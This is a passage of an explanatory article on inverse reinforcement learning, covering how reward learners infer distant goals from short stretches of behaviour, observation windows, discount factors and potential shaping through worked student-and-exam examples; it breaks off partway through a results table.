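# Inferring long-term goals from short-term actions in reward learning

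## What it means to infer a distant goal from nearby actions

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants and represents it as a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the person values it. The evidence is mostly short stretches of behaviour, but much of what people want lies weeks or years away. For example, a student who studies every night for a fortnight may enjoy studying, may dislike it but want a good exam result at the end of term, or may be studying out of habit and no longer think about why. Her behaviour over those fourteen evenings looks the same in each case, but the right way to help her depends on which explanation is true.

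In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans use studying every night for a test as their example of a long-term plan, a series of actions that are unpleasant at the time and worthwhile only for their eventual result. Explaining exactly why such plans are hard to infer from behavior requires some vocabulary.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process is the usual model of someone making choices over time. A state $s$ includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the student, this is the date, how many evenings she has already studied, and whether the exam is still ahead. An action $a$ is what she does in that state, either study or rest. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the value she places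 on doing $a$ in $s$, apart from its later consequences. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes her behavior without explaining it.

People act for the sake of later rewards too, so the theory needs a total. The discounted return adds up the rewards along a course of events and gives less weight to the later ones:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

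The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a poor choice of it causes trouble of its own. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The two parts of the right-hand side are the reward for the evening itself and the value of what it leads to. A student who hates studying but badly wants to pass has a negative $R$ for studying and a high $Q^*$ for it. Her choices follow $Q^*$, but an observer wants to know $R$, including the reward she receives on the day of the exam.

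Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually with the states, actions and transitions already known. Inverse planning infers a goal by working out which goal would have led a planner to take the observed actions. The two are closely related because a goal is a simple kind of reward function, with a small negative reward on every step until the person reaches a certain state and zero reward after that.

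### From actions to a belief about rewards

Neither inference can start without a behavioural model, an assumed rule by which a person's rewards produce her actions. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give in its standard form:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

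Better actions are exponentially more likely, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always picks the best action. Suppose she has two actions, one with a Q-value higher by 1, and $\beta = 1$. She takes the better one with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^0) = 2.718/3.718$, or 0.73. At $\beta = 3$ the probability is 0.95. For a given $\beta$, the probability depends only on the gap between the Q-values. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares the machine-learning work with its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) conclude that even perfect knowledge of someone's policy reveals only the differences between Q-values, not their levels.

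The formula does not explain why anyone takes the worse action. Bayesian IRL usually treats this as error. Economists derive nearly the same formula by assuming that the student always does what is best for her, but that some of her reasons (a headache, a friend in town) are hidden from the observer and follow a particular probability distribution. The difference matters to someone who wants to help her, because an evening off is a lapse under the first explanation and a good decision under the second.

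With a behavioural model in hand, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions and, after seeing states and actions $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$, arrives at

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The transition probabilities drop out, since they are the same whatever the person wants.

Suppose the student has $\beta = 1$, and ignore discounting, since a fortnight is short. If she enjoys studying, let an evening of study be worth 1 to her and an evening of rest 0. If she is studying for the exam, let an evening of study be worth −1 to her at the time but add 2 to the value of her eventual result, with rest again worth 0. Under both hypotheses, studying beats resting by 1, so she studies each evening with probability 0.73, and the probability of fourteen evenings in a row is about 1 in 80. A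 larger $\beta$ would raise that probability equally for both. The product in Bayes' rule is therefore identical for the two reward functions, and watching her study every evening for a fortnight doesn't change the observer's beliefs about which one she has.

On the evening after the exam, studying still gains her 1 if she enjoys it but now loses her 1 if she does not, so the probability that she rests is 0.27 if she enjoys studying and 0.73 if she does not. One such evening of rest multiplies the odds that she was studying for the exam by 2.7, and three multiply them by about 20. If the observation window (the stretch of behaviour that the learner sees) closes the day before the exam, it includes none of these evenings, however detailed its record of earlier evenings.

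Habit fits the scheme worst of all. A student who studies after dinner on 73% of evenings out of habit, whatever is at stake, is not acting on a reward function, but IRL will still infer one. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability fits any behaviour perfectly. For this student, that reward is $\log 0.73 = -0.31$ for studying and $\log 0.27 = -1.31$ for resting, a gap of 1 again. A learner whose only hypotheses are reward functions will therefore mistake the habit for a preference for studying.

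### Where actions and goals come apart

The exam is one example of people making a sacrifice now for a later benefit. Others are training for a race, saving money, and sitting through a dull course to get the qualification. An observer who looks only at the immediate reward will mistake a negative reward for a positive one, and the more unpleasantness the person tolerates for the sake of the goal, the more she will seem to like it.

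People also use practised skills when a better option is available. A driver takes the road he has taken for ten years although a new bypass would save him five minutes. He chose the old route as one unit, which the technical literature calls an option, and did not weigh each turn. An observer who treats every turn as a fresh decision may wrongly conclude that he prefers something about the old road itself. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which presents a method for imitating a demonstrator from a few examples, partly addresses this problem by applying the Boltzmann rule twice, once to the choice of strategy and once to its execution, with a separate reliability parameter for each. The strategy rule favours plans that a person can carry out robustly over plans that work well only with luck. This accounts for a sensible preference for the familiar, but not for a driver who would be better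 off on the bypass even allowing for his practice on the old road.

Temptation also makes it harder to infer a distant goal from nearby actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to write a paper, cares about it, and relaxes every day until the last. Finishing early is slightly better in their example, so a fully rational person would either do the work on the first day or never do it. If we assume Alice is fully rational, one idle day already implies that she cares little about the paper. The usual way to avoid that conclusion is to model her as a hyperbolic discounter, who gives too much weight to immediate rewards.

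The Boltzmann rule handles some of these cases better than others. Studying for an exam is the right policy for someone who wants to pass, so the rule can account for it as long as the learner looks far enough ahead. But the driver and Alice deviate from their best action in the same direction day after day. With two actions available, the rule never gives the worse one a probability above 1/2, whatever the value of $\beta$, so eight idle days out of nine have a probability of at most 1 in 256 if working was the better choice on each of them. A learner that keeps the rule can either lower $\beta$ and treat Alice as close to random, or lower its estimate of what the paper is worth to her, and both are wrong. This mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the person really acts is called misspecification, and more data of the same kind does not fix it.

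### Predicting a person and acting on her behalf

Predicting what someone will do the next day requires little knowledge of their long-term goals. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A system that correctly infers her goal but gets a few details wrong may well be less accurate.

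Two reward functions that were indistinguishable for a fortnight can give opposite forecasts once circumstances change. Suppose a friend gives the student a set of notes that replaces all her remaining evenings of study. If she was after the exam result, further study now lowers her reward by 1 and gains her nothing, so the probability that she studies falls to 0.27. If she enjoys studying, the probability stays at 0.73. This reflects a general result that Rawat and Rust trace to work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999. You can add to any reward function a bonus for the states an action is likely to lead to, and subtract a matching amount for the state the person leaves, without changing the best policy. Along any path, these additions cancel, apart from a constant at the start. But the bonus depends on the old transition function, so if the transitions change, the additions no longer cancel,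 and the altered reward function can have a different best policy from the original. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards in city traffic and then fails on country roads.

A system that acts for someone brings about changes of this kind itself. An assistant that believed the student loved studying would fill her free evenings with more studying, would have no reason to pass on the notes, and would keep recommending textbooks after the exam. One that believed she wanted the result would hand over the notes at once. Until the assistant acts, both beliefs fit the record equally well.

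The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips in Google Maps, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A trip ends at its destination, usually within the hour, so the traveller reaches the goal while still being observed. The roads are also much the same the next day. The result is therefore little evidence that IRL can infer goals that lie beyond the observation period.

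Steinhardt and Evans extend the argument with the example of Bob, a long-term smoker. Bob would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, because he is in denial about his health or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behavior well everywhere, including in situations nobody has yet observed. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they conclude that standard IRL would miss his values even with unlimited data.

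That argument assumes more than the one about the notes, because it needs the premise that Bob does not value smoking. They support this premise with what people know about addiction from experience, not with a formal test. Anyone who thinks a preference is just a disposition to choose will say that Bob prefers to smoke and that the algorithm has made no mistake. This objection does not defeat the student's case, because there the wrong reward function eventually makes wrong predictions. The reward function inferred for Bob does not, so whether his case is a problem for reward learning depends on what one takes values to be.

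### Origins

The economist Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938 to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases, since nobody could measure their satisfaction directly. As AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, work on eliciting preferences has typically dealt with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them, and an action can serve a distant goal only as part of a sequence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) continues the economic approach by applying it to agents who must spend effort gathering information before they choose, and estimates both what they want and how much effort attention takes.

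Engineers had met the same problem as inverse optimal control, which Bajgar and colleagues date to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first methods for solving it. Ng and Russell also named its central difficulty, degeneracy, which means that any given policy is optimal under many different reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. As a heuristic, they proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but the person's real reward function may not be the one with the widest margin.

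Inverse planning came out of cognitive science research on how people understand one another's actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants animations of a figure moving through a maze with three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked which goal the figure was heading for. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short way to goal B. When the figure walked around the wall instead, participants rated B less likely well before the figure reached any goal, apparently because a figure that wanted B would have used the gap. The predictions of a Bayesian model in which the figure plans approximately rationally and occasionally changes goals correlated with participants' ratings at 0.97.

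A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the figure last moved towards, reached 0.96. On most trials the latest step was enough to identify the goal. The rule failed mainly on a small set of trials in which that step was ambiguous and the earlier detour was the only clue. Those trials resemble the student's evenings, each of which is ambiguous on its own, but they were still much easier. The maze was 17 squares wide and 9 high, and every possible goal was marked with a letter, so participants never had to think of a goal they couldn't see.

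## Choosing which behaviour to observe

The easiest way to learn someone's long-term goal is to observe her until she reaches it, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a learner will usually have such data. Internet services log a great deal of behaviour, but mostly as short records of many people. Hardly any service tracks one person thoroughly for years, both online and offline.

### Following people and sampling them

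Econometricians distinguish panel data, which follow the same people over time, from repeated cross-sections, which sample different people at each date. Most opinion polls during an election campaign are cross-sections. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a speech by Hillary Clinton after which her support rises by 2%. 2% of voters may have switched to her from Donald Trump, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away. The polls are consistent with both explanations, and a pollster would have to interview the same voters again to tell which is true.

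When people have long-term plans, an observer may mistake people at different stages of one plan for people with different plans. Imagine two towns of students who follow the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. Their exams fall on different dates, so on any evening half the students in each town have an exam ahead and half have finished. In the first town, every student dislikes studying but wants to do well, and so studies with probability 0.73 before the exam and 0.27 afterwards. In the second town, nobody cares about exams. Half of the students enjoy studying and study with probability 0.73 all year round, and the other half dislike it and study with probability 0.27. On an average evening, half the students in each town are studying.

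A learner that samples new students every night will never tell the towns apart, however large its samples. Observing the same students on two consecutive evenings hardly helps, because few of them sit an exam in between. The learner has to observe each student from before the exam until some time after it.

Snapshots would be enough to tell the two towns apart if each one came with the date of the student's exam, since the rate of studying falls from 73% to 27% after the exam in the first town and stays at 50% in the second. Estimation methods often make stronger assumptions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) assumes that every trajectory comes from the same probability distribution, and it pools the transitions. Pooling is harmless if everyone wants the same thing and the recorded state includes everything that affects their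 choices. In the second town, pooling would imply that students are indifferent between studying and resting, although none of them are. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that demographic data could help by showing shifts within each subgroup, but they are not sure that this would be enough. The town's average is of little use to an assistant that works for one particular student.

### Gaps in the log

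Google and Facebook have long records of individuals, but mainly of what they do online. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia for a class. The log probably includes this reading, but it is much less likely to show that she took the final exam, passed it, or later got an internship, although her e-mails might reveal some of this. Even a recording of everything on her screen would miss the exam, which she takes in person. The log therefore includes most of the effort but very little of the reward, and another year of the same log would have the same gap.

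Random gaps, such as those in GPS signals from cars, are less serious. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, compute the likelihood of a route with missing segments by solving systems of linear equations, and the number of systems does not grow with the number of gaps. Their method beat conventional ones on a real-world dataset. A gap in the middle of a drive has a recorded point on either side, and the road network limits the possible routes between them. The exam, however, comes after the last relevant record, and only an assumption about what the reading was for connects the two.

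Some methods that learn from partial trajectories need the later part of the trajectory. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that earlier work compared what an expert did after a given state with what the learned policy would do from there, which is impossible while the trajectory is still under way.

A log can also omit what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted the walk.

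### Which evenings carry information

Return to the student with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, and call the two explanations of her studying A (an evening of it is worth 1 to her) and B (it costs her 1 and adds 2 to her exam result). Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product over evenings into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(B \mid \text{data})}{P(A \mid \text{data})} = \log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(a_i \mid s_i, B)}{P(a_i \mid s_i, A)}$$

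An evening on which her action is equally probable under A and B adds $\log 1 = 0$ to the log odds, so ten evenings of study before the exam leave the odds unchanged. Each evening of rest after the exam adds 1 to the log odds, so five of them multiply the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. If the odds were even at first, they are now about 148 to 1 in favour of B.

Even if B is true, the probability that she rests on all five evenings is only about 0.21. She will probably study on one or two of them, and each evening of study lowers the log odds by 1. The average gain is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 per evening, so five evenings typically bring the odds to about 10 to 1, which is still higher than any number of ordinary evenings before the exam could bring them.

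Observations are informative when the hypotheses predict different behaviour, and an observer can often identify such observations before collecting any data. The table lists four kinds of evening. On the second, noisy neighbours make studying worse by 1. On the third, the student has past exam papers, which double what an evening of study adds to her result.

| Evening | Probability of studying under A | Under B | Odds of B if she studies | Odds of B if she rests |
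|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the exam | 0.73 | 0.73 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Noisy, before the exam | 0.50 | 0.50 | unchanged | unchanged |
| With past papers, before the exam | 0.73 | 0.95 | × 1.3 | ÷ 5.7 |
| After the exam | 0.73 | 0.27 | ÷ 2.7 | × 2.7 |

The noise changes her behaviour by the same amount under both hypotheses, so her response to it doesn't help us infer her goal. The past papers do separate A from B, because they change what studying leads to without making it more pleasant. The contrast holds more generally. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2013) studies data that end before the person's planning horizon, which is how far ahead she looks. The version published in 2020 shows that such data are enough to predict how someone would respond to a temporary change in payoffs, even though the payoffs themselves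 remain unknown. Watching her respond to such a change therefore cannot help identify the payoffs. Her response to a change in the transitions generally can't be predicted from the same data, so it is worth observing.

The evenings after the exam favour B so strongly only because her feelings about studying stay constant under both A and B. A student who loves the subject until she sits the exam, and is sick of it afterwards, would behave exactly as B predicts on all fifteen evenings. Arcidiacono and Miller propose constant payoffs as one assumption for recovering payoffs from a short panel. Another is that some variable affects the transitions but not the payoffs, as the past papers do. On an evening with past papers, the student who later tires of the subject would study with probability 0.73, and the student who only wants the result would study with probability 0.95.

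### Windows that close before the payoff

Often the data stop before the event a person is preparing for, such as an exam, and nobody can collect more. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2022) gives the example of a worker whose choices are recorded for only part of her working life. Her choices in those years also depend on payoffs in later years, so an analyst who considers only the recorded years will mistakenly attribute the influence of the later payoffs to the earlier ones.

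The remedy is to add a term for the value of the state in which the window ends. If the window covers times 0 to $K$, the student acts to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^{K+1} V(s_{K+1})$$

where $V(s_{K+1})$ is the return she can expect from then on. Leaving $V$ out amounts to assuming that nothing after the window matters to her.

Let $n$ be the number of evenings she has studied, and suppose the end state is worth $cn$ to her. If an evening of study is worth $u$ in itself, its advantage over resting is $u + c$, and the learner can infer only that $u + c = 1$ from her behaviour before the exam. With $c = 0$ the learner gets $u = 1$, which is hypothesis A. With $c = 2$ it gets $u = -1$, which is hypothesis B, and every other pair with the same sum fits equally well. The uncertainty is larger if some evenings can add more to the result than others.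 Arcidiacono and Miller take as given the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden reasons behind her choices and a payoff of zero for resting. They prove that the number of undetermined quantities is then at most one fewer than the number of states in which the window can end. After ten evenings, $n$ can take 11 values, from 0 to 10, so up to ten quantities remain undetermined.

Setting the end value to zero removes the ambiguity, but it makes the inferred payoffs depend on the length of the window, a drawback Arcidiacono and Miller call "crippling". The learner infers that studying is worth 1 if the window closes the night before the exam, but −1 if the window runs well past the exam and the learner's model includes a reward for the result. Keeping the end value as an unknown avoids this bias but leaves the ambiguity between A and B unresolved.

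In some engineering problems, the learner needs only the extra term for the future. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) simulated a system under optimal control for 100 steps and tried to recover the three weights in its cost function from a window of the run. Existing methods, which did not account for the future beyond the window, needed about 25 steps to find the right weights when the window started at step 1, and about 60 when it started at step 3. When it started at step 6 or later, they settled on wrong weights until the window reached the end of the run, and gave a negative weight to the feature whose true weight was largest. Jin and colleagues added unknowns for the influence of the future and recovered the right weights after around 20 steps.

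They also give a test of whether a window is long enough. An optimal path must satisfy a set of linear equations in the weights and the unknowns for the future, and the window is long enough once those equations have only one solution, up to scale. The three costs in the simulation arise throughout the run, so even a short window can contain evidence about all of them. An exam mark does not vary during term, so any weight on it would satisfy the equations and the window would fail the test. *Learning Objective Functions Incrementally by Inverse Optimal Control* (2020) combines several segments when no single one is sufficient, but this would help with the student only if at least one segment included something like the past papers or the weeks after the exam.

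Some choices made before the exam do reveal how much students value what comes after it. Arcidiacono and Miller discuss choices that end the problem, such as a firm's exit from an industry, and choices that reset it, such as replacing a bus engine. The equivalent for students is dropping the course, after which their earlier evenings of study have no further value. If dropping out is worth the same at every stage, a lower dropout rate among students who have studied $n$ evenings means that they expect more from staying. Under the economists' version of the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, $V(n)$ is a constant minus $\log P(\text{drop} \mid n)$. Among students who want the exam result, each extra evening adds about 2 to $V$ as long as few of them drop out, so the dropout rate falls by a factor of about $e^2$, or 7. Among students who only enjoy studying, the rate does not depend on $n$. But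 if dropping out is more embarrassing after weeks of work, the rate will fall even among students who do not care about the exam.

A similar comparison fails if the student doesn't discount future rewards. Studying tonight and resting tomorrow leaves the student with the same $n$ as the reverse order, so comparing the two cancels out the unknown value of the exam. But it also cancels out how much the student dislikes studying, which the learner is meant to infer.

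### If the whole policy were known

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who included Steinhardt and Evans's post in a series on value learning, added a note that short-term data would not be a problem for a learner that had the person's entire policy. That policy includes what the student would do after the exam, or on an evening with past papers, as long as the state description covers those things, so the learner could tell A from B without waiting for the exam.

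Even with known transitions and a known discount factor, the student's full policy would not determine her rewards. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a policy consists of $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities, whereas a reward function has $|S||A|$ values. Rawat and Rust explain that one way to close the gap is to assume the value of one reward in every state, for example that the reward for resting is always zero. If the student values rest more when she is tired, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though they reproduce her policy perfectly. Observing her in several environments can reduce the need for such assumptions.

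Even a complete policy is not enough to identify the behavioural model. An observer who knew what Alice would do on every day before every deadline still could not tell, from that alone, whether she was pursuing strange rewards rationally or ordinary rewards impatiently.

In practice, a learner never observes a person's entire policy, so it has to extrapolate from the states it has seen. But predicting what the student will do after her first exam depends on why she is studying, which is what the learner is trying to infer.

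### Judging a dataset

Someone choosing data for this purpose can check four things before relying on the results.

1. Does the window include the time when the goal pays off, or at least a choice, such as dropping out, that depends on the payoff? If not, the model needs an unknown end-state value. Refitting the model on a shorter window is a useful check, because if the inferred rewards change a lot, the cut-off may be responsible.
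2. How long does the record follow each person, compared with the length of the plan? If nothing links one person's records together, each record should at least show what stage she has reached.
3. Which events could never appear in the log, and are they the ones that people are working towards? A log with many random gaps may be better than a nearly complete one that always misses the exam.
4. Did anything change the consequences of an action without changing how pleasant it was? To find out how much the data can show, write down the rival reward functions and compute the probability that each gives to the recorded actions. Records on which they agree add nothing to the evidence, however many there are, and high predictive accuracy will not expose the problem, as the example of the 99 boring days showed.

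## Setting the planning horizon and the discount rate

The calculations about the student have so far ignored discounting. This makes little difference over a fortnight, but when a goal is months or years away, the discount factor a learner assumes can determine which goal it infers.

Suppose someone gives up a reward of 1 now to get a reward of $R$ ten steps later. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ (which some papers call the discount rate), the later reward has a weight of $\gamma^{10}$, so the sacrifice is worthwhile only if $R > 1/\gamma^{10}$. $R$ must exceed about 1.1 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, about 2.9 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 1,024 if $\gamma$ is 0.5. Depending on $\gamma$, the same sacrifice could mean that she wants the later reward slightly more than what she gave up, or a thousand times more.

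Few learners would infer a reward of 1,024. A Bayesian learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.5$, and whose prior makes such large rewards unlikely, will favour another explanation, most obviously that she enjoyed the sacrifice. A fixed planning horizon has a stronger version of the same effect. If the learner assumes that she looks only nine steps ahead, a reward at the tenth step has no weight, so no value of $R$ can explain what she did.

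Interpreting a discount factor also requires knowing how long a step is. At 0.99 per day, a reward a year away has a weight of about 0.026, so it has to be about 39 times as large as a reward today to have the same discounted value. At 0.999 per day, the weight is 0.69. As a rough guide, the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps and 0.9 to about 10. If each step is a minute, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 minutes.

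### Moving reward between means and ends

Knowing the right discount factor does not remove the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. Later work calls it partial identifiability, because even unlimited data cannot narrow the candidates to one reward function. Under exponential discounting, an important source of it is Ng and colleagues' adjustment from 1999, known as potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula. Every state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the new reward function is

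$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Along any path, the discounted sum of the extra terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This constant cannot affect anyone's choices.

As an example, a student can be in one of three states: unprepared, prepared or finished. While unprepared, she can study and be prepared the next day, or rest, miss the exam and be finished. Once prepared, she can sit the exam or skip it, and both leave her finished. Her reward is −1 for studying, 3 for sitting the exam and 0 for everything else, and her discount factor is 0.9. We then assign the prepared state a potential of 3 and the other two states a potential of 0.

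| Choice | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Study, while unprepared | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 |
| Rest, while unprepared | 0 | 0 |
| Sit the exam, once prepared | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Skip the exam, once prepared | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

With the original rewards, the Q-value of studying is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, and the Q-value of resting is 0. After shaping, studying earns 1.7 immediately and nothing later, so its Q-value is still 1.7. Sitting the exam has a Q-value 3 higher than skipping it in both cases. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, she studies with probability 0.85 and sits the exam with probability 0.95 with either reward function.

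Under the original reward function, the student values studying only as a means to the exam. After shaping, she enjoys studying for its own sake, gets no reward from the exam, and sits it only because skipping it would upset her. Potentials between 0 and 3 give mixtures of these two reward functions.

This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) collects earlier results showing that the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational policy differ only by potential shaping and by redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in that environment. A learner with the right behavioural model, discount factor and transitions could therefore identify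 which of any two study plans suits the student better, even if it could not determine whether she likes studying.

The difference matters again if a friend's notes would leave her prepared even if she rested. With the original rewards, resting is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and studying 1.7, but a learner with the shaped rewards still values resting at 0 and expects her to study. The shaping formula would add 2.7 to resting if resting led to the prepared state, but the learner has never seen that happen, and redistribution allows any reward for an outcome with zero probability. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee the best policy after an arbitrary change in the transitions or the discount factor.

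### Assumptions that rule shaping out

If the learner fixes the rewards for resting and for skipping the exam at 0, it rules out the shaped rewards in the table, which give skipping a reward of −3. But skipping an exam may well be unpleasant, so its true reward may not be 0. Rawat and Rust describe a more convincing case, a 2026 study of people who pay to read serial fiction one episode at a time. A reader who quits gets nothing further from the serial, so it's reasonable to set the value of quitting to zero. With that value fixed, the researchers could separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from her hopes for later ones.

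Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, builds the shaping formula into the learner. One neural network estimates the reward and another estimates the potential, so that the potential can account for whatever depends on the environment. According to Rawat and Rust, a simulated four-legged robot trained this way found a new crawling gait after the researchers disabled two of its legs, while one trained by a method that matches the expert's behaviour failed completely. The proof that the method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, assumes deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. The student's dislike of studying depends on an action, and with such rewards a change in one network can again offset a change in the other.

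A learner that observes the same person in a second environment doesn't need to assume how she feels about resting in each state. In the first environment, the student's choice shows that the value of studying plus the discounted value of being prepared exceeds the value of resting by 1.7. In the second, she has the notes and will be prepared whether she studies or rests, so her choice depends only on how she feels about the evening itself. She studies with probability 0.27, so the learner infers that studying is worth 1 less to her than resting. Rawat and Rust report the general result, which Cao and colleagues proved in 2021, that two environments with sufficiently different transitions identify the reward function up to a constant. The person must want the same things in both environments.

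Two people with different degrees of patience can provide the same information. Suppose a second student has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. For her, studying beats resting by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, compared with 1.7 for the first student. If the learner is given both discount factors and sets the value of resting to 0, it can equate the difference of 1.2 with (0.9 − 0.5) times the value of being prepared. Being prepared is therefore worth 3 and studying is worth −1, which the learner can calculate without observing either student at the exam. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards.

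The assumption of identical rewards is the weak point for human data, because students who plan further ahead may also care more about their results. If the patient student valued the exam at 4 and the other at 3, the gaps would be 2.6 and 0.5. The same subtraction would then give the exam a value of 5.25 and studying a value of about −2.1, which are both wrong for both students.

### Estimating the discount factor

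Most applied work assumes a discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite Magnac and Thesmar (2002) among the papers showing that behaviour alone does not determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. They also report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) identified the discount factor under certain restrictions on rewards and the assumption of rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities.

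Economists often use an exclusion restriction, which needs a variable like the past papers, one that changes what studying leads to but not how pleasant it is. The number of evenings left before the exam could also serve. Let each evening of study be worth $u$ to her at the time and add $c$ to her result. When the exam is $k$ evenings away, studying beats resting by

$$g_k = u + \gamma^k c$$

The learner can estimate each $g_k$ from how often she studies at that distance from the exam. Subtracting one gap from another removes $u$, and dividing one difference by another removes $c$:

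$$\frac{g_2 - g_3}{g_1 - g_2} = \gamma$$

With $u = -1$, $c = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, she studies on 77% of evenings three days before the exam, 81% two days before and 85% the day before. The gaps calculated from the unrounded probabilities are 1.187, 1.43 and 1.7. They increase by 0.243 and then by 0.27, and the ratio of these increases, 0.243/0.27 = 0.9, is $\gamma$. The learner can then solve for $c$ and $u$ as well. In principle, the learner can therefore infer her patience, her ambition and her dislike of studying before the exam takes place, from how her effort rises as it approaches.

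In practice, the rise from 77% to 85% is small, and the formula divides one small difference by another. By the usual approximation for sampling error, a learner would need about 190,000 observations at each of those three distances to estimate $\gamma$ with a standard error of 0.05. Wider spacing greatly reduces this number. At one, eight and fifteen days before the exam, the gaps are 1.70, 0.29 and −0.38, and the corresponding ratio equals $\gamma^7$. About 220 observations at each distance then give the same precision. A short window therefore provides little information about the discount factor, even when the model is exactly right.

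The model may also be wrong. If nerves make studying more unpleasant in the last week, the exclusion restriction fails and the learner attributes their effect to the student's discounting. The constant ratio also fails if a person gives special weight to the present. Wrong beliefs are harder to detect. Suppose the student's discount factor is really 0.99, but she thinks that on each evening there is a 9% chance that the exam will be cancelled. Her weight on the result then falls by a factor of 0.99 × 0.91, or about 0.90, with every evening of delay, and she behaves like a student with a discount factor of 0.9 who expects the exam to go ahead. Assuming rational expectations rules out the first student, even though she could be helped by being told that the exam is certain and the second student could not.

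### Using a short horizon on purpose

Some learners use a horizon that their designers know to be too short. One reason is that planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced receding-horizon IRL, which looks for a reward function that would produce the expert's behaviour in a planner that plans only $h$ steps ahead, acts, and then replans from the new state. With an unlimited horizon, this is ordinary IRL. With $h = 0$, the planner can't look ahead, so the reward function has to encode directly which action the expert prefers in each state, which amounts to imitation.

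They tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid with coloured cells. The expert got a reward of 1 for reaching a blue cell and −10 for entering a red, green or purple one. After four demonstrations, the learners faced two new starting points and one case in which the goal had moved. The table gives the number of obstacles each learner hit on its way to the goal.

| Learner | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time |
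|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (imitation) | 1 | 4 | never arrived | 0.27 s |
| Horizon 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
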